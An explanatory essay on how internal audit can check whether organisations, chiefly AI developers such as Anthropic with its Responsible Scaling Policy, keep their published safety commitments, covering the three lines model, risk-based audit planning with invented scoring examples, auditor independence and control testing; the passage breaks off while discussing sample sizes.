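# Internal audit as a check on whether organisations keep their published commitments

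## What internal audit is, and what it means to audit a promise

In an internal audit, a team inside an organisation checks for the board of directors whether the organisation has its risks under control. The practice grew out of bookkeeping, but internal auditors now examine almost any activity, which can include the organisation's public promises about how it will behave.

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy under which it would test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In the October 2024 entry of its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that its most recent tests had finished three days late. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic found three other lapses in the same review and judged that all four posed minimal risk.

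Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models. These are typically catastrophic risks, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of control over the AI system itself. As of May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

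Nobody outside Anthropic could have spotted a three-day delay. Inside the company, the researchers who ran the tests knew when they finished, though they may not have had the policy's deadline in mind. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a safety framework and practically everyone else, including senior management, the board, customers and governments. A board can approve a public promise and have little idea, a year later, whether staff are keeping it. Internal audit exists to close that kind of gap for the board.

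### Two meanings of "internal audit"

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the term "internal audit" causes some confusion. In corporate governance it refers to a specific team, the internal audit function, that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and whether they work. The team is organisationally independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, a smaller group of board members. Its head is usually called the chief audit executive. Elsewhere, and often in writing about AI, people use "internal audit" for any audit that an organisation's own staff carry out. Engineers who test their employer's model against a list of ethical principles are doing an internal audit in this loose sense, even if they report to the manager who built the model.

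Schuett notes that one group of scholars distinguishes internal from external auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. By that test, METR, an outside research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would count as an internal auditor.

The difference matters for the late tests. To explain how it found them, Anthropic says "we reviewed how well we adhered to the framework". A reader can tell from this that someone at the company did a check, but not whether they answered to the people whose work was late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, also commits the company to a regular internal review of how it implements the policy, without specifying who will do the review or whom they will report to. Such a review may be honest and thorough, but it is an internal audit in the strict sense only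 if the reviewers are independent of management and report to the board.

Internal audit gives the board assurance, the profession's term for a conclusion, backed by evidence, on whether something meets stated criteria. A criterion is the standard against which the auditor compares what people did. For Anthropic's original promise, the criterion was the three-month interval, and the evidence would have been the dates on which successive rounds of tests finished.

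### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual description of who checks whom. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the profession's international association, published it as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" and updated the text in 2024.

The first line is the people who deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the risks of that work. At an AI developer, they would include the researchers who have to run the safety tests on time. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, security and risk management, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. For instance, they might keep a calendar of every deadline in the safety framework and chase teams that fall behind. The third line is the internal audit function. Its auditors would leave the chasing to the second line and examine whether it gets results and whether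 the calendar matches the framework. They would then tell the board what they found.

The "lines" are roles, and the IIA stresses that they need not match departments or operate in sequence. One person can deliver a product and also monitor its risks. Only internal audit is independent of management. According to the IIA, compliance and risk staff are never fully independent, even if they report directly to the board, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions.

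Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports of possible noncompliance and decides how to interpret the policy where judgment is needed. The IIA would class these as management's tasks, however conscientiously the officer performs them. If the officer tells the board that the company has kept its policy, the board is therefore hearing management's account of its own conduct. The IIA applies the same reasoning to its own members. A chief audit executive who takes over decisions about statutory compliance, for example, can no longer offer independent assurance on that area.

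The board stands above all three lines. It delegates running the organisation to management and receives separate information from management and from internal audit. It also hires and fires the chief audit executive and approves the audit plan, which helps keep the auditors independent of the managers they examine.

External auditors and regulators serve different people from internal auditors. Brink (1978), in *Internal Auditing*, explained that the external auditor's main task is to give an opinion on the annual financial statements, on which creditors and investors rely. The internal auditor, by contrast, has no direct responsibility to third parties and, as an employee, is less independent. This is an awkward fit for a published commitment, because the organisation makes its promise to the public but the internal audit report goes to the board. Outsiders benefit only if the board acts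 on the report or discloses it.

According to Schuett, most listed companies have implemented the three lines model, and it is especially popular in finance. It also has critics. Adopting the model establishes who is supposed to check whom, but not how well they do it.

### From the accounts to the whole organisation

Ramamoorti (2003), in *Internal Auditing*, traces the practice of owners checking on the people who look after their property to the Near East of around 4000 BC. Formal internal audit departments appeared around the turn of the 20th century, when businesses had grown too large for managers to follow every transaction, and they concentrated at first on payroll fraud and losses of cash. Few organisations had one in 1941, when 24 charter members founded the IIA in New York. Brink, who was involved, recalled that these departments mostly checked low-level accounting and operating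 procedures and reported to a lower-ranking finance executive. Their remit widened after the war. By 1957 the IIA's statement of an internal auditor's responsibilities included finding out how far a company complied with its own policies, plans and procedures, which is close to auditing a promise. The IIA approved its first professional standards in 1978, and by the early 1990s auditors were choosing their work by risk. The client also changed. Writers used to call internal auditors the "eyes and ears" of management, but the IIA now applies the phrase to their work for the board. The current rules, the IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025.

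### A promise as the object of an audit

A published commitment is harder to audit than a law or an internal rule, because outsiders rely on it and the organisation controls its wording. The organisation did not write the law and cannot change it. It writes its own internal rules, such as a cap on travel spending, but outsiders do not rely on them.

An organisation that controls the wording of its commitments can change the criterion it is audited against. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Several of the changes were minor, but the rewrite of February 2026 was not. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The company now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit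 to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could become less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary posted on the day of the rewrite, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

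Conduct that would have broken the policy in 2025 may comply with it in 2026, so an auditor has to establish which version applied at the time. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by committing to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. The board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body.

It is harder to tell a sensible correction from a convenient one. When Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, it said that the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline a nuisance would write the same thing. The change log doesn't give readers enough information to judge which it was, though someone who had seen the test schedules and talked to the researchers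 could form a view.

Commitments also vary greatly in how vague they are, even within a single document. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers posed by its models, every three to six months. An auditor can test that by checking the publication dates. Anthropic also says it will "aim to minimize redactions" in the public version of the report, but it is hard to say how many redactions would clearly break this promise. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress on them publicly. An auditor could check the grading, but a missed goal would not in itself be a breach.

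Anthropic promises either to keep to a Risk Report's description of a safeguard or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. A safeguard could therefore lapse without breaching the promise, provided that Anthropic reported the lapse. The auditor would have to look for unreported departures, which takes much more work than confirming that the safeguard exists.

Ambiguity had already caused trouble in the 2024 review. The policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how autonomously a model could work, and Anthropic had replaced some of them with tasks it considered better. On one reading of the policy, this was a lapse because Anthropic should have amended the text as well. Anthropic was interpreting its own policy, and an auditor who always accepts the interpretation of the people being audited will find few breaches.

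### Keeping a promise and promising enough

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review, and a company can pass either one and fail the other. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation would be enough to control the risk. They prefer "review" to "audit" because "compliance audit" usually implies a legal obligation, and because audits tend to be more formal and provide more assurance.

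A promise can be fully kept and still fall short, as a change at Anthropic illustrates. The company had a security standard, ASL-3, for protecting its more capable models against threats such as theft. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working under the influence of a state. Before that, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

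If Anthropic then met the amended standard in every detail, a compliance reviewer would have nothing to report. A skilled employee who wanted to steal a model might still succeed, because the standard did not require protection against such a person. There may be good reasons for leaving insiders out, such as a judgment that the threat is remote for now. An adequacy review would examine that judgment, but a compliance review would not. Anthropic does not dismiss the threat. In its 2026 recommendations for the industry, it calls on developers whose AI can automate research to show that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access could not use that AI to do catastrophic harm.

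Internal audit, as the IIA defines it, covers both questions, since its auditors give assurance on the adequacy and effectiveness of risk management. Reviews by outsiders can be narrower. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to commission a third-party review of its policy roughly once a year, and that review will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance. A compliance reviewer checks conduct against the promise itself, however loosely worded, but a reviewer of adequacy needs a criterion from somewhere else. Financial auditors can use recognised accounting standards. AI safety has no standards that settled, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may hold very different views of what good risk assessment and mitigation look like.

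## How audits are planned and chosen

Internal auditors rarely have time to examine everything an organisation does, so many of its promises go unaudited in any given year. The audit plan determines which ones. Even a company with honest and skilled auditors can fail to notice that it has broken a promise if the plan leaves that promise out.

Standard 9.4 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) sets the main rules for the audit plan. The chief audit executive must base the plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, repeat that assessment at least once a year, and take input from the board and senior management. The board must approve the plan. The IIA's practice guide *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (July 2025) explains the steps in more detail, but it is advisory. Even the Standards are binding only where they use the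 word "must". They use "should" for preferred practice, which includes several of the safeguards against management's influence on the plan.

### Finding the promises

Auditors start by learning how the organisation sets objectives, who makes the decisions and how it handles risk. They read strategic plans, board minutes, policies, regulatory filings and the risk register, which is management's list of what could go wrong. They also talk to directors, executives and ordinary staff. In its guide, the IIA recommends informal conversations as well as formal meetings, because employees may raise concerns informally that they wouldn't raise in a meeting.

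The auditors can then draw up an audit universe, a list of everything they could audit. It may include departments, processes, computer systems, projects and legal requirements, as well as suppliers that the organisation has a right to audit. The IIA doesn't require an audit universe, but having one lets the auditors link risks to specific items on the list.

A published commitment can enter the audit universe as its own item or as one of many risks under a broader item such as "model security". The choice can change the risk rating. In one example in the IIA's guide, auditors rate eight risks for each item from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for impact, and add up all sixteen ratings. A total of 32 or less counts as low risk. Suppose one of the eight is a safety promise that staff are very likely to break, with catastrophic results (5 and 5), and the other seven are trivial (1 and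 1). The item scores 24, which counts as low risk. Listing the promise separately keeps the trivial risks from obscuring it.

Either way, somebody has to know that the promise exists. The documents that the IIA suggests reading include public filings and the organisation's policies, but no register of promises. Auditors who follow the guide will probably find a promise in a formal policy, but they could easily miss one that an executive made in a blog post or in testimony to a legislature. The IIA mentions that some organisations compare the audit universe with the organisation chart to check for gaps. This would reveal a missing department, but a promise often belongs to no single department. If a company promises to tell its board about incidents within 72 hours, keeping that promise depends on the engineers who notice the incident, the managers who judge how serious it is and whoever contacts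 the directors. The audit universe could include all of these people and still omit the promise.

The guide's advice on sustainability is the part most relevant to published commitments. In it, the IIA says that investors look for public statements on environmental and social risks, and that auditors should understand how the organisation's efforts match its stakeholders' expectations. The same reasoning applies to any promise that outsiders rely on.

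The obvious remedy is an inventory of commitments. It would record each commitment's exact wording, the date and place of publication, the person responsible and the control meant to ensure that the organisation keeps it. When the wording changes, the old version should stay on file. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years, so an inventory could need frequent updates. The second line, probably the compliance team, is best placed to maintain it. Internal auditors can then search the company's public statements to check whether the inventory is complete, which they could not do impartially if they had compiled it.

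### Scoring the risks

Auditors usually judge a risk by its impact and likelihood. They also distinguish inherent risk, the risk if management did nothing, from residual risk, the risk that remains after management's controls. The IIA notes in its guide that managers tend to think in terms of residual risk, whereas auditors have to ask whether the controls work.

The guide includes a sample impact scale that rates regulatory, operational and financial harm to the organisation. On the financial measure, 1 is a loss of less than $1 million and 5 is a loss of more than $25 million. On the regulatory measure, 1 means lax enforcement or small penalties and 5 means penalties that could shut down part or all of the organisation. A voluntary promise that no law backs would score 1 on the regulatory measure, even if breaking it endangered the public. The IIA offers the scale only as an example, and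 auditors can add their own measure of harm to the people who rely on a commitment. If they don't, safety promises may rank below routine financial risks.

Suppose an AI developer has made six commitments. For each one, its auditors have scored the impact and likelihood of a lapse from 1 to 5, multiplied the two scores, and estimated how many days an audit would take. The figures are invented.

| Commitment | Impact | Likelihood | Score | Days needed |
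|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Test models for dangerous capabilities before internal use | 5 | 4 | 20 | 90 |
| (b) Have two people approve every access to model weights | 5 | 3 | 15 | 80 |
| (c) Report incidents to the board within 72 hours | 4 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| (d) Publish a report within 30 days of releasing a model | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| (e) Maintain a reporting channel free of retaliation | 4 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
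| (f) Commission an outside review every year | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A lapse on (a) or (b) could therefore do grave harm. The tests score higher for likelihood because staff in a hurry to use a new model have a reason to skip them. The yearly review comes last because a company is unlikely to forget it and a delay would do little damage.

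The tie between (d) and (e) is suspicious, because multiplying likelihood by harm gives both lapses a score of 8, as though they mattered equally. A late report is likely but not very harmful. Retaliation against someone who reports a danger is less likely, but it could silence everyone else who knows about it.

One problem is that the scores are only ranks, but multiplying them assumes that an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2. On the financial scale in the IIA's guide, a 2 is a loss of $1 million to $5 million and a 4 is a loss of $10 million to $25 million. At the midpoints, $3 million and $17.5 million, a 4 is nearly six times as bad as a 2. Multiplying those midpoints by the likelihood scores gives 12 for (d) and 35 for (e). Even this is crude, because the likelihood scores are ranks too.

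Adding impact and likelihood, as the IIA does in its simplified example, still leaves (d) and (e) tied at 6. But the IIA advises generally giving impact more weight than likelihood. One way to do this is to square the impact before multiplying by likelihood. Then (e) scores 32 and (d) scores 16, and the order of the other four stays the same.

A formula can't correct a bad input, though. The auditors may have given retaliation a likelihood of 2 because few employees had complained of it, but employees also stay silent when they fear retaliation.

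### Fitting the audits into the year

The IIA's guide estimates how much auditing a team can do by starting from 2,080 working hours a year for each full-time employee and subtracting leave, training, meetings and other work that doesn't advance the plan. The chief audit executive contributes little audit time, since managing the function typically takes about 80% of their hours.

An audit team needs the right skills as well as enough hours. An auditor who can check an access log may be unable to judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. The chief audit executive can train staff, hire an outside firm or borrow an expert from elsewhere in the company as a "guest auditor". At an AI developer, the obvious guest auditors for (a) would be the researchers who run the tests, but they should not audit their own work.

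Suppose the developer's auditors have 240 days. The chief audit executive holds back 20%, or 48 days, for unplanned work such as an investigation after an incident. (The IIA recommends that the plan include a reserve but doesn't specify its size.) That leaves 192 days for the six audits, which would take 280.

Working down the ranking, (a) and (b) take 170 days. Adding (c) brings the total to 210, which is 18 days too many. The chief audit executive has several ways out:

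- Leave out (c) and spend 20 of the remaining 22 days on (d). This fills the calendar neatly, but the board would learn whether the company publishes its reports on time and not whether the board itself hears about incidents on time. It would also settle the tie between (d) and (e) by price, as (e) needs 40 days.
- Take 18 days from the reserve. All three of the top-ranked audits then fit, but only 30 days remain for surprises.
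- Narrow the work. The auditors could spend 22 days on (c) and look only at the most serious incidents, or trim 18 days from (a) or (b). They could then conclude less from what they found.
- Use someone else's work. If the compliance team has already checked the incident reports, the internal auditors may rely on that. The IIA requires them to document their reasons and holds them responsible for the conclusion.
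- Ask the board for more resources. Another 18 days would cover (c), and another 88 would cover all six commitments, in both cases with the 48-day reserve intact.

The highest total score is a poor basis for choosing audits, because the points don't measure amounts of harm that can sensibly be added up, and maximising them favours audits that take few days. The highest-scoring combination here is (a), (c), (d) and (e), which takes 190 days and scores 48, while (a), (b) and (d) takes the same time and scores 43. But the first combination leaves out the audit of access to model weights, one of the two commitments whose breach would do the most damage.

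With these figures, using the reserve seems the best temporary solution. The board would rely on incident reporting to learn that the other safeguards had failed, so leaving it unaudited for the sake of 18 days would be a poor choice. But the choice isn't the chief audit executive's alone. Under Standard 9.4, the board must hear how limited resources affect coverage and why the plan omits any audit of a high-risk area. It must also hear about conflicting requests for the auditors' time and about limits on the scope of their work or their access to information.

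If the chief audit executive left out (c), they would therefore have to state plainly in the board paper that internal audit would not check the 72-hour promise that year because of a shortage of 18 days. The IIA also recommends listing the audits that would come next if the function had more resources, which here would be (c), followed by (e) and (f). Directors who approve the plan after reading this have knowingly accepted the gap. However, if the company set the threshold for "high-risk" at a score of 15, the chief audit executive would still have to report the shortage but would not have to give the board a specific explanation for omitting (c).

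### From draft to fieldwork

Real plans are less tidy, and the Port of Los Angeles, a city department, publishes papers from its internal auditors that let readers follow one for most of a year. Its *Draft Audit Plan* (2025), dated 29 August, set out two scenarios for discussion. They shared five items and differed on the sixth, which was either work on a "Clean Port" grant or a compliance audit of a permit for SA Recycling. In the Port's *City of Los Angeles Harbor Department's Fiscal Year 2026 Internal Audit Plan* (2025), the auditors asked the board on 6 November to adopt a final list.

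The accompanying table, the Port of Los Angeles' *Draft Audit Plan*, lists three audits and three consulting jobs, which give management advice without assurance. Outside consultants were to audit general computer controls, controls in a software application and a grant. The port's own staff were to do the consulting jobs, on vessel management, succession planning and staffing needs in finance and accounting. The grant audit comes closest to checking a promise, because a recipient normally accepts conditions along with the money. The table doesn't give risk scores, hours or reasons for choosing these six items.

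The port's internal audit team was short-staffed. In September, Steelman, Shah and Hyman told the port's audit committee about the director's retirement and a vacant auditor post (*Internal Audit Report*, 2025). The division was still setting up its charter, the document that defines its authority. By January, an acting director was in charge (Shah and Hyman, *Internal Audit Report*, 2026). The audit of computer controls began on 27 February 2026, and the auditors expected to issue the report in June (Port of Los Angeles, *Internal Auditor Report to Audit Committee*, 2026). About ten months would then have passed between the August draft and the first of these audit reports, long enough for a fast-moving company to release several products and rewrite its promises.

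For this reason the IIA requires auditors to keep the plan up to date. The annual assessment is a minimum, and auditors may need to revise the plan every quarter or even every month where conditions change quickly. The board must approve significant changes, such as cancelling or postponing an audit of a major risk. The chief audit executive should agree with the board and senior management beforehand on what counts as significant. If a change can't wait for a meeting, the board should hear of it immediately and approve it formally as soon as possible.

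The San Diego County Regional Airport Authority's *Audit Committee Agenda* (2026) records a mid-year revision to the audit plan. In February, staff asked the committee to accept the revised plan and recommend it to the board, which required five votes in favour. This procedure makes it harder to drop an audit without anyone noticing.

An audit can also fall behind schedule without anybody cancelling it. The Orange County Internal Audit Department's *Annual Risk Assessment & Audit Plan for Fiscal Year 2025-26* (2025) assigns more than 63% of its hours to audits carried over from the previous year's plan. Such a backlog may have good reasons, like vacancies or urgent requests, but a board that approved an audit of a commitment last year shouldn't assume that the audit has been done.

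### The formal conditions of independence

A sound method for choosing audits helps little if the people being audited can overrule it. The IIA addresses this mainly in Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, and Standard 8.1, on the board's dealings with the auditors. Both set requirements for the chief audit executive and "essential conditions" for the board and senior management.

The conditions are less binding than their name suggests. If the directors or senior managers reject one, the chief audit executive must explain how its absence could harm the function's work. The chief audit executive can then either agree that the condition is unnecessary, and record the reasons and whatever will compensate for its absence, or conclude that the function does not conform to the Standards. So an outsider who learns that a company's auditors follow the Standards can't assume that every condition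 is met.

The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, so managers cannot on their own dismiss one who schedules an unwelcome audit. The safeguard on pay is weaker, since the IIA asks the board only to give senior management its input on the chief audit executive's evaluation and remuneration. For everyday administration, the chief audit executive usually reports to an executive, preferably the chief executive. This is a problem if that executive also runs something under audit. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury. At an AI developer, the counterpart would be one who reports to the head of research and audits the safety tests.

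The board is also supposed to make sure that management doesn't interfere when the auditors set the scope of their work, carry it out and report the results. Managers interfere if they block access to records, staff or premises, or take too long to hand over information. The auditors need unrestricted access to whatever their mandate covers. They would need the full record of who had opened the model weights to audit (b), and confidential complaints to audit (e). A company may have sound security and privacy reasons for guarding both, so it's best to settle the auditors' right to see them in the charter, before there is a dispute.

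Managers can also interfere less visibly, by getting the audit budget cut. Suppose managers at the invented developer can't strike an audit from the plan but persuade the board to cut the auditors' time by a third, from 240 days to 160. After the 20% reserve, 128 days remain. The safety tests take 90 of them, and the remaining 38 are too few for either (b) or (c). The board must approve the budget, and the chief audit executive must tell it promptly what a shortfall would mean. The IIA counts a cut as a threat to independence if it leaves the audit function unable to do what its charter requires.

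The chief audit executive should meet the board without management present at least once a year, and the IIA considers quarterly meetings a leading practice. Senior management should know about these meetings unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the subject is misconduct by a senior manager. When the chief audit executive and senior management disagree about an audit's scope or findings, Standard 8.1 requires the chief audit executive to give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to step in. The chief audit executive must also confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year and report any incidents that may have compromised it.

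All of these conditions depend on a board that is separate from management. The IIA defines "board" as the highest governing body, but if an organisation has none, its head or senior management can fill the role. The auditors would then report to the people they audit. A company whose chief executive dominates the board may have a similar problem, even if its charter is sound.

### How management can still steer the plan

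Managers can influence what the auditors examine without breaking any of these rules. Standard 9.4 requires the chief audit executive to take their input into account, which is useful because they usually know most about where things go wrong. At the Port of Los Angeles, the Executive Director, the Executive Director's chief of staff, senior managers of key divisions and the chair of the audit committee all contributed to the plan. But managers may also have an interest in keeping some subjects out of the plan.

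In the invented example, a small change to one score is enough to alter the plan. Suppose the head of security assures the auditors that the two-person rule is working well, and they lower the likelihood of a lapse from 3 to 2. The score for (b) drops from 15 to 10, which puts it behind (c). The auditors now schedule (a) and (c), which take 130 days. The remaining 62 days are too few for (b) but enough for both (d) and (e). The head of security may have been sincere, but the assurance has removed the audit that would have tested the rule.

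The IIA's guide also contains a sample scoring system in which "management awareness" is a separate factor. An item scores 5 if managers have a specific concern about it, 2 if they have none and 1 if they can demonstrate effective control. This factor has little direct effect, since it can shift an item's total by at most 0.4 on a scale from 2 to 10. The auditors' rating of the control environment has three and a half times as much weight, and managers can influence that too if the auditors depend on them for information.

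Management can influence the audit plan again once it has been drafted. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to discuss the draft with senior managers, often one at a time, and to address their concerns before presenting a revised version to the board. These discussions can catch mistakes, such as a planned audit of a system that the company is about to replace, but they also mean that the directors may never see what the auditors first proposed. Managers can also crowd out unwelcome audits by asking for so much advice that the auditors have little time left to test anything.

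Auditors can guard against this by checking management's view of the risks for themselves. The IIA states that they should review and validate the main risks in management's system, and should rely on management's information only if they have concluded that its risk management is effective. Auditors who followed this advice would have wanted evidence, perhaps from an earlier audit, and not just an assurance, before lowering the score for (b). Auditors can also rank commitments by inherent risk, which a manager's confidence in the controls does not reduce. On that basis, (b) might well rank alongside (a).

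Auditors can also ask people other than managers about risks. OIPA, the independent performance auditor at SANDAG, the regional planning agency for San Diego, planned to survey employees, stakeholders and the public to inform its next risk assessment, according to OIPA's *Annual Work Plan* (2025). This approach suits published commitments because the people who rely on a promise may be the first to suspect that something is wrong. They would be less help with an AI company's promise to restrict access to its model weights, since nobody outside the company can see who opens them.

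Disclosure rules give the board some protection. The chief audit executive must report requests to replace planned assurance work with advice, as well as the reasons for omitting a high-risk area. In its guide, the IIA also recommends explaining any decision that overrides the risk ratings. None of this would expose a request to change the ratings themselves, because the plan would still follow the altered ratings. To catch that, directors would have to ask which ratings had changed since the first draft and who had asked for the changes.

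An outside assessor must review the internal audit function at least every five years, and the IIA recommends that the review cover its risk assessment and audit plan. This could reveal a pattern of convenient omissions, though possibly years after the first one. The guide's sample scoring system works faster because it raises an item's score the longer the item goes without a review. Items get the top rating on that factor after four years without a review, or three if they involve compliance or a high impact.

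A board can also ask for certain commitments to be audited every year, whatever they score. Regulators in finance and some other industries already require certain audits at fixed intervals. If the developer's board asked for yearly audits of (a) and (b), only 22 of the 192 days would be left for everything else, and the auditors would have little room to respond to new risks. The IIA advises chief audit executives who face this problem to keep the compulsory audits as narrow as the rules allow.

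## How a commitment is tested and the correction followed up

In commitment (b), the invented AI developer stated publicly that two people approve every access to its model weights. Over the past year, its staff opened or copied the weights 4,000 times. The auditors have 80 days to establish whether the developer kept this commitment all year. If it didn't, they also have to see that managers correct the fault, which can take much longer.

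### From a sentence to criteria

Before testing a commitment, the auditors need a criterion that specifies who must do what, by when, and what would prove it. The published sentence leaves most of this open, including whether the person asking for access can be one of the two approvers, whether an approval covers one access or a week of them, and whether it can come after the access. "Access" clearly includes an engineer copying the weights to a laptop, but it could also include an automated job that loads them many times a day.

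After talking to the security team and senior management, the auditors might settle on this:

> Before anyone opens or copies the weights of any model, two authorised employees other than that person approve the request in the access system. The system records their names, the reason for the request and the time of each approval.

This version covers access by people but not by automated jobs. There may be a good reason for that, but a reader of the published sentence could well have assumed that "every access" included the jobs. Each such choice can narrow the commitment a little, so the auditors should record their choices and tell the board wherever the criterion is narrower than an ordinary reading of the public text.

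Standard 13.4 treats the choice of criteria as an internal matter. Auditors must assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. If the criteria are adequate, auditors must use them. Otherwise, they must identify better ones in discussion with the board, senior management or both. The IIA considers criteria adequate if they are relevant, fit the organisation's objectives and produce reliable comparisons. Auditors don't have to find out what the public took a promise to mean, even though the people who rely on the promise never see the company's private interpretation of it.

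The IIA also advises auditors to tell managers which criteria the audit will use and to document what both sides agreed. Otherwise, a manager asked about a missing approval can reply that the policy never covered that kind of access.

### Three ways to assess a safety framework

A safety framework contains dozens of such sentences, and Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of assessing whether a company complies with them.

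The easiest test is to compare conduct with the commitment as written. The reviewer grades each commitment, for example as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily match each grade to the published commitment. But if a commitment is loosely worded, two reviewers may grade the same conduct differently.

Another option is to translate the commitments into controls. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the outcomes each commitment requires and the controls that support each outcome. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each outcome. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough to deploy, remains accurate after deployment. The controls include two people designated to monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each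 release.

For commitment (b), the controls might be software that blocks access to the weights until two people approve it, a list of approvers updated every quarter, and an alert whenever anyone reaches the weights another way. Staff can follow controls like these more easily than a vague policy, and the reviewer can tell the company exactly what to fix. But controls cost money to design and may be too rigid when new risks emerge. People may also mistake having the controls for keeping the commitment, when all three could exist in a year when somebody copied the weights with only one approval.

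The reviewer can also translate the commitments into processes and rate how mature each process is. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. On their five-level scale, a company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts. At level 3 it has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the results in its decisions. At level 5 its forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters. The company sets a target for each process, often level 3, and complies with the commitment if it reaches the target.

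Maturity levels suit promises to keep doing something that is hard to define, such as forecasting or, in the invented example, maintaining a reporting channel free of retaliation. They suit (b) badly, because a company with an excellent approval process has still broken its promise if a single access went unapproved. Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers seldom use maturity levels to assess compliance, and leave them out of all the approaches they suggest to AI companies. For (b), the auditors would do best to use the controls to guide their tests, then judge the results against the published sentence.

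### "As appropriate" and "may consider"

Many commitments are far vaguer than (b). A company that says it "may consider" outside advice can't break that promise, because it is also free not to consider it. A promise to consult outside experts "as appropriate" is slightly easier to audit, because it implies that somebody judged what was appropriate. The auditor can ask who made that judgment, when and on what grounds. If nobody can produce any record of the question coming up in twelve months, the auditor can't call this a breach, but can report that the company has no working process for deciding when to consult.

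The auditor may find a firmer criterion elsewhere. The IIA accepts internal targets, industry standards, established practices and even procedures that aren't formally documented. If the research team consulted an expert before each of its last four releases, the auditor can ask why it didn't do so before the fifth. But it would be unfair to report a departure from habit as a broken public promise.

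If the auditor finds nothing firmer, they should report that compliance can't be determined. Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers will sometimes have to do this, and suggest requiring them to list the commitments that need a clearer definition. Such a list is more useful to a board than passes on commitments that were too vague to break.

The company can then rewrite the vague commitments so that a specified event triggers a specified action. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They recommend specifying the conditions that would trigger consultation. For instance, a company could promise to consult two outside experts whenever a model's test score comes within 10% of a danger threshold. An auditor could check that promise against the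 test results and the company's correspondence with the experts.

Their other example is Google DeepMind's statement that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially". They would want the company to specify which sources of new information it will rely on, how it will decide which measures to adopt and who is responsible for putting them in place.

### Design and operation

A control can be so badly designed that the company would break its commitment even if everybody followed the procedure. It can also fail in operation, because staff ignore a sound procedure or the software stops working. Auditors test design and operation separately because they can infer little about one from a good result on the other.

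Testing the design of (b) is narrower than an adequacy review. The auditors check whether the system would ensure that two people approve every access, but they don't assess whether two approvals are enough to prevent a theft.

The auditors can begin with a walk-through, following one request from when an engineer submits it until the file opens. They then look for ways around the system. The requester might be able to approve the request from a second account, or an administrator of the storage system might be able to open the files directly. There may also be an exception for times at night when only one approver is awake. With permission, the auditors can also try to open the weights with a single approval. The IIA suggests assessing design during planning because this helps auditors identify the key controls to test further. For example, if administrators never need approval, there is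 little point in testing how carefully other staff obtain it.

A walk-through shows that the control worked once, while an auditor was watching. To test whether it worked all year, the auditors need the access log for the whole year, which they should extract themselves. The IIA considers information more reliable if auditors obtain it directly, corroborate it and take it from a well-controlled system, so a spreadsheet prepared by the head of security is weaker evidence.

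The log may also be incomplete, because it contains only the requests that went through the approval system. The auditors can compare it with the storage system's record of who opened the files. Any access that appears only in the storage record bypassed approval. Homewood and colleagues class both system logs and walk-throughs as highly confidential, so a company may be more willing to open them to its own auditors than to an outside reviewer.

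Sometimes the evidence no longer exists, for example because the storage system has deleted its records for March. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024), the 2017 standards required sufficient and reliable information but gave auditors no instructions for when they couldn't get it. Under the current Standards, auditors must decide whether to report the lack of evidence as a finding. For a published commitment they usually should, because the company can't show that it kept it in March.

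### How many accesses to check

Checking 4,000 accesses by hand would be slow, so the auditors might check a random sample. Its size depends on the breach rate they want to be able to rule out.

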